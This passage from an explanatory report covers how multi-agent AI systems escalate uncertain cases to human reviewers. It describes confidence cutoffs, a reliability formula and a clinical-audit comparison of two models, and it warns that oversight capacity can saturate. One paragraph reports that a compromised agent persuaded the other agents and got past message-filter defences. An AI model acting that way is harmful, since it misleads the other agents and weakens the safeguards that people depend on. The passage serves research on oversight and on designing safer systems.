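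This repair requires the designer to know in advance which questions will come with unanimous wrong peers, and a designer who knew that could remove the messages instead. For ordinary debates, Wang and colleagues' method is more practical because it includes the agents' usual mix of good and bad influence on each other. The designer must repeat the calibration if the models, prompts or kinds of question change.

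The system could also keep each agent's private answer from before the discussion and use those answers to decide whether to escalate. In theory, a threshold set on answers that agents gave alone still applies to these private answers, though neither study tested this. But the escalation decision would not get any benefit from the discussion.

Message filters may fail when an agent is compromised. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that existing resilience defences did not stop the harm, but training the other agents to resist it largely did.

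### Choosing which completed tasks people should review

The people who receive escalated cases also make mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include these mistakes when they measure the reliability of a system:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Overall reliability is ca + (1 − c)h, where c is the share of tasks that the system accepts without review, a is the share of accepted tasks that it gets right, and h is the share of reviewed tasks that end up right. For example, if a system accepts 70% of tasks and gets 80% of them right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, overall reliability is 56% + 27% = 83%.

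Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the task is to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searches the patient's record, gives a verdict and states its confidence. If the confidence is below a cutoff, the completed audit goes to a person.

They used half the cases to choose the cutoff that needed the least review while reaching a reliability 5 points above the target. They then tested that cutoff, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower confidence limit for its reliability reached the target, which made it less likely to qualify by chance.

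| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Audits that people must review to reach a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence was probably a better guide to which audits were wrong. The number of different confidence values also limits where a designer can place the cutoff. One system used five values across all its audits, while another used 36.

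The formula also shows that, with h at 90%, people reviewing audits at random would have to check nearly half of them to reach 81%, which is the target plus the margin. Choosing audits by confidence therefore saved work for both systems. Random review of about a fifth of the audits would be enough to reach the 76% target itself, so much of the review is needed only for the safety margin. With more test cases, the designer could use a smaller margin.

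Chatrath and colleagues assumed the 90% success rate for reviewers rather than measuring it. Escalated audits may be harder than average, so the true rate could be lower. If reviewers got only 80% right, reliability would fall by 3.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Sonnet 5 at the same review rates. Even with better agents, reliability will depend on reviewers' accuracy as long as people handle a large share of the cases.

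Reviewers also have limited time, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. The conformal rule of Wang and colleagues flagged at least 38% of their test questions after the last round. At that rate, a system that handled 10,000 cases a day would send at least 3,800 to people. Lowering the coverage target reduces this load. Changing the target from 95% to 90% in the version that stopped at the first single answer raised the share of law questions the system could answer by itself from 6% to 21%, but doubled the share of right answers that the sets could miss. The designer therefore has to choose the target and the number of reviewers together, and decide in advance what happens to cases that no one has time to review.
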